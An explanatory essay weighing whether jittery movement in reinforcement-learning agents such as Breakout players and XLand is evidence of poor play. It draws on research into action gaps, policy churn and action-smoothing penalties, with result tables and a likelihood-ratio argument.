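In the longest critical comment on *Jitters No Evidence of Stupidity in RL*, a reader agrees that a lot of jitter comes from the lack of a small penalty for movement, and doesn't usually object to rapid switching that serves a purpose. But jitter still troubles the reader, who thinks it could be a symptom of badly estimated action values and could also make learning harder.

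The screen barely changes from one frame of Breakout to the next, so the critic would expect a well-trained agent's estimates for each action to barely change either, and the same action to keep the highest estimate. If the paddle goes left, then right, then left again, the critic concludes that tiny differences between frames are causing large changes in the estimates. The critic imagines the exact shade of a single pixel at the edge of the screen deciding the direction, and compares this to adversarial attacks, in which small, deliberately chosen changes to an image make a network misclassify it.

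The critic worries that jitter resembles exploration by random actions, which they consider about the worst kind, and that it makes it harder to work out which actions brought a reward (the credit assignment problem). Ten seconds of Breakout contain 150 decisions. If the agent happened to twitch in some pattern before scoring, training may reinforce the twitches along with the move that mattered, producing what the critic calls "superstitious agents".

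Finally, the critic thinks that better agents tend to act more like humans. Professional Go and chess players found that AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system, played much more like a human than weaker programs did. This is weak evidence about jitter, because players in a board game make one move per turn and so can't jitter. The critic also thought that the XLand agents jittered less than the Deep Q-Network, although 1a3orn had offered both as examples of erratic movement. The critic concludes that a jittering agent, however good, could probably be better.

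In reply, 1a3orn conceded the point about exploration but remained unsure about trained policies. Even the best possible policy is sometimes indifferent between actions. 1a3orn would then want the network to keep many weak hypotheses available, and a small change in the input could switch it from one to another. An agent can't move the paddle tentatively, so a weak preference produces the same movement as a strong one.

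1a3orn added that agents trained on enough different tasks might develop something like curiosity. They would then favour one action on a faint hunch where a more narrowly trained agent would be indifferent. If so, jitter should become rarer as training becomes broader, which is close to what the critic observed.

### The action gap

Another of 1a3orn's readers compared the mechanism behind jitter to the stock market. As new information gradually arrives, the estimated difference in value between two actions fluctuates, and the agent switches actions whenever the difference crosses zero.

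*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) uses "action gap" to mean the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. As with the action cost in the Breakout example, the agent can pick the wrong action only if this gap is at most twice the largest error in its value estimates.

Suppose an agent has two actions, and the errors in its estimates of them are independent, normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and redrawn every frame. At 15 decisions a second, the agent would behave as follows.

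| Action gap | Chance that the second action looks better | Changes of action per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7.5 |
| σ | 24% | 5.5 |
| 3σ | 1.7% | 0.5 |

The critic objects to errors that change every frame. Errors that stay the same cause no jitter, even when the actions are equally good. Jitter of this kind therefore needs both a small gap in value between actions, which is a feature of the game, and fast-changing errors, which are a flaw in the agent. The critic is right that there is a flaw, though it does no harm when the actions are equally good.

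A small gap is not always harmless, though. In an example from Bellemare and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to eat cake or abstain. Eating brings a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of putting the agent in a bad state permanently. The example is set up so that eating once is worse than abstaining by a small amount ε. An error of ε can be enough to make the agent prefer cake. It then eats at every opportunity and loses ε/(1 − γ/2) in total, or nearly 2ε if the discount factor γ is close to 1.

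In their more realistic bicycle simulation, the agent must keep its balance and ride to a goal one kilometre away, making a decision every hundredth of a second for 50,000 steps or more. No single step matters much, so the gaps in value between actions are tiny, but the steering as a whole decides whether the agent arrives. With a coarse approximation of the action values, the standard learning rule at first produced policies that circled the goal forever, while a rule that widens the gaps soon produced successful rides. 1a3orn's argument is therefore strongest where actions are equally good, as when the Breakout ball is far away, and weaker where a task has many very short steps.

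Bellemare and colleagues also tried widening the gaps in Atari games. Their version of a method called advantage learning lowers the estimate for each action in proportion to how far it already trails the best one:

new estimate = usual estimate − α · (value of the best action − value of this action),

with α between 0 and 1. Repeated many times, this multiplies the gap by 1/(1 − α), so with α = 0.9 a gap of 0.01 becomes 0.1. A gap of zero stays zero, so the method can't settle a true tie.

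Across 60 games, this one change to the Deep Q-Network raised scores significantly in 37 and lowered them in one. A variant that also favours repeating actions did better than the plain method in 16 games and worse in 6. These results fit the critic's view that steadier preferences go with better learning. But the researchers didn't measure jitter. Their change also made the value estimates lower and more realistic, which may explain some of the improvement.

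### Policy churn

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that the preferences of such agents are unstable during training. In two quite different agents trained on Atari games, a single network update changed the preferred action in roughly 10% of situations. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median answer was 1,000. Over the ten million updates of a typical training run, the preferred action in an average situation changes about a million times.

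Most of these changes were between actions with different effects. Wider action gaps reduced the churn, and so did replacing deep learning with a simpler linear method. Schaul and colleagues think churn arises when a network receives noisy updates and every update can affect its output in every situation.

Churn occurs when training updates the network. A finished agent's network no longer changes, so churn cannot move the paddle in a video of a finished agent. Some churn could be visible in a video made during training, since one of the two agents updated its network every 16 frames, or nearly four times per second of play. For finished agents, the finding supports the critic only indirectly. It shows that a deep network's preferences can be easy to upset, but by a change in the network rather than in the picture on the screen.

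The finding also supports 1a3orn's argument, because an agent can play excellently while its policy churns. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of situations per update late in training, when the agent's play was arguably optimal. Many different policies can earn the same return, so an agent can keep moving among them without earning less.

Churn also helped the agents explore. When Schaul and colleagues switched off random actions after the first 2% of training, agents still learned well in many games. When they also had the agent act on an older copy of its network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games. They expect churn to produce more consistent behaviour than random actions, which the next action tends to undo. So 1a3orn may have been right to concede that twitching from frame to frame explores poorly, but unstable preferences can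 help agents explore over longer periods.

### Training agents to move more smoothly

A more direct test is to remove the jitter and measure how the return changes. Ahn and colleagues did this with five simulated tasks: running with a four-legged body (Ant), a one-legged body (Hopper) and a two-legged body (Walker), landing a spacecraft, and swinging up a pendulum. They trained ten agents on each task with each of two standard methods, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

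Their smoothing method adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = usual loss + (k/K) · λ · (average squared change in action from one step to the next).

Here k is the number of steps so far, K is the total number of steps, and λ is the penalty's final strength. The penalty starts at zero and grows, so the agent can learn the task before it learns to move smoothly. The researchers measured jitter with a smoothness score, which breaks the sequence of actions into frequencies and weights fast oscillations more than slow ones. A lower score means smoother actions.

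| Task and method | Return, standard | Return, smoothed | Score, standard | Score, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 1411 | 2973 | 1.464 | 0.127 |
| Ant, SAC | 3656 | 4251 | 2.286 | 0.557 |
| Hopper, PPO | 2658 | 3002 | 1.162 | 0.222 |
| Hopper, SAC | 2656 | 3046 | 1.507 | 0.259 |
| Walker, PPO | 3510 | 4071 | 1.682 | 0.407 |
| Walker, SAC | 4189 | 4714 | 1.268 | 0.419 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 221.2 | 227.2 | 0.209 | 0.194 |
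| Lunar Lander, SAC | 275.9 | 278.2 | 0.424 | 0.196 |
| Pendulum, PPO | −217.7 | −183.9 | 0.469 | 0.343 |
| Pendulum, SAC | −149.3 | −149.0 | 0.984 | 0.291 |

The average return rose in every row, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two returns overlap in every row except Ant with PPO. That row best supports the critic, since the jittery agents performed poorly and the smooth ones got more than twice the return. Lunar Lander with SAC supports 1a3orn's view. The score fell by more than half and the return hardly changed, so the jitter had been doing little harm.

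The comparison has several confounds. The researchers chose the smoothest setting that kept the average return above a minimum, which partly explains why smoothing didn't reduce the return. Some of the tasks, including Hopper, also deduct reward for effort, so a smoother agent may earn more by saving effort without running any better.

The penalty also changes how the agent learns, so a difference in return between the standard and smoothed agents need not come from the jitter itself. Ahn and colleagues found that applying the penalty at full strength from the start lowered SAC's return on Ant from 3656 to 2572, while phasing it in raised the return to 4251.

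Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, report an experiment that partly addresses this last problem. They took SAC agents that had already learned their tasks and trained them further to move more smoothly. On Walker, the jitter score fell from 0.836 to 0.715 and the return from 4467 to 4419. On Lunar Lander, the score fell from 0.296 to 0.227 and the return from 280.1 to 278.8. Across four tasks, the score fell by 15% on average with no significant change in return. At least this part of the jitter neither helped nor hurt the agents' returns, though most of the jitter remained.

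Other methods smooth an agent's actions but make it perform worse. In Ahn and colleagues' comparison, LipsNet++, which limits how strongly the policy reacts to changes in its input, reduced PPO's jitter score on Walker from 1.682 to 0.993 and its return from 3510 to 2344. In Kwak and Hwang's experiments, an older method called CAPS reduced PPO's jitter score on Hopper from 1.709 to 0.281 and its average return from 2902 to 2362. Ahn and colleagues suggest that methods of this kind also restrict changes of action that the task requires, so the lower returns aren't evidence that the jitter was useful.

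Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, agree with the critic about the cause of jitter. They write that errors in the estimated values make a policy prone to extreme outputs, which appear as jitter when sensor readings are noisy. But in their experiments, smoothing reduced the return on Ant, where the aim is to move as fast as possible. Ahn and colleagues found the opposite on the same kind of task, so the effect of smoothing depends heavily on the method.

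Noise exposes a weakness that an agent's ordinary return can hide. Ahn and colleagues added random errors to what their trained agents observed on Hopper and Walker. With errors of up to half of each reading's normal variation, the standard PPO agents on Hopper lost 49% of their return and the smoothed ones lost 42%. For SAC, the losses were 58% and 39%. The smoothed agents also lost a smaller share on Walker with both methods. Similarly, Kobayashi and Yamanaka found that a real four-legged robot fell over after sudden sideways commands under the standard policy but stayed upright under a smoothed one. These results support the critic's worry about oversensitive agents, although the damage appears mainly in conditions harder than an ordinary game.

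### What "no evidence" means

Most of these experiments ask whether an agent would do better if it jittered less. A viewer who sees a jittery agent on video has a different question: is it a weak agent or a strong one? Jitter is evidence of weakness to the extent that it is more common among weak agents than among strong ones. The relevant number is the likelihood ratio,

probability of jitter in a weak agent / probability of jitter in a strong agent.

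After we see the jitter, the odds that the agent is weak are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the jitter is not evidence either way.

As a made-up example, suppose half of all agents are weak. If moving doesn't reduce reward, and 90% of weak agents and 80% of strong ones jitter, then seeing an agent jitter raises the probability that it is weak from 50% to 53%. If moving does reduce reward, and 60% of weak agents and 10% of strong ones jitter, the probability rises to 86%.

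With these numbers, smooth movement is evidence of strength even when an agent isn't penalized for moving. Only 10% of weak agents and 20% of strong ones move smoothly, so seeing smooth movement lowers the probability that an agent is weak to 33%. A viewer could reasonably count a steady paddle in an agent's favor without counting a twitchy one against it.

Nobody seems to have measured these probabilities across a broad range of agents, but the standard agents in the smoothing experiments allow a rough check. In Ahn and colleagues' results, SAC earned clearly more reward than PPO on Ant, Lunar Lander and Pendulum, and was more jittery on all three. On Walker it earned more and was smoother. In Kwak and Hwang's experiments, SAC earned more on all six tasks and was more jittery on three of them. Always picking the smoother agent as the better one would have been about as accurate as tossing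 a coin. But two training methods are a small sample, and some of these tasks penalise effort.

1a3orn's title is therefore slightly too strong, since a ratio of exactly 1 would be a coincidence, but the ratio may well be close to 1 where the reward doesn't penalize movement. This is compatible with the critic's conclusion that a jittery agent could probably be better, because the critic compares an agent with an improved version of itself, while 1a3orn compares it with other agents. In Ahn and colleagues' table, SAC's Ant agents had the highest smoothness score, meaning the least smooth movement, yet they earned far more reward than PPO's, and smoothing improved them further.

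### "Stupider than a mouse"

In a separate summary of DeepMind's work, 1a3orn called the XLand agents "probably significantly stupider than a mouse", though still among the smartest artificial agents built by 2021. 1a3orn was also tempted to say that they were the first artificial agents that could sensibly be compared to a mouse.

The summary discusses the agents' abilities and limits without bringing up jitter. The agents could work with another player to gather five objects from around the world, stop a sphere from rolling to the bottom of a slope without holding it, and choose the right path to a cube that had gone out of sight. They did not perceive their reward during these tests, so they had to recognise for themselves when they had reached the goal. 1a3orn found this at least slightly more impressive, because the agents couldn't just fiddle with things until a reward arrived.

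Among other tasks, the agents failed those with several ramps and with the co-player who would have followed, and one that required herding another player towards a set of objects. 1a3orn noted that a human could easily do all of this, but was unsure how much to conclude because the tasks were very different from those in training. The program that generated the training worlds had excluded any that required a ramp, and 1a3orn strongly expected that the agents would have learned such tasks with somewhat broader training.
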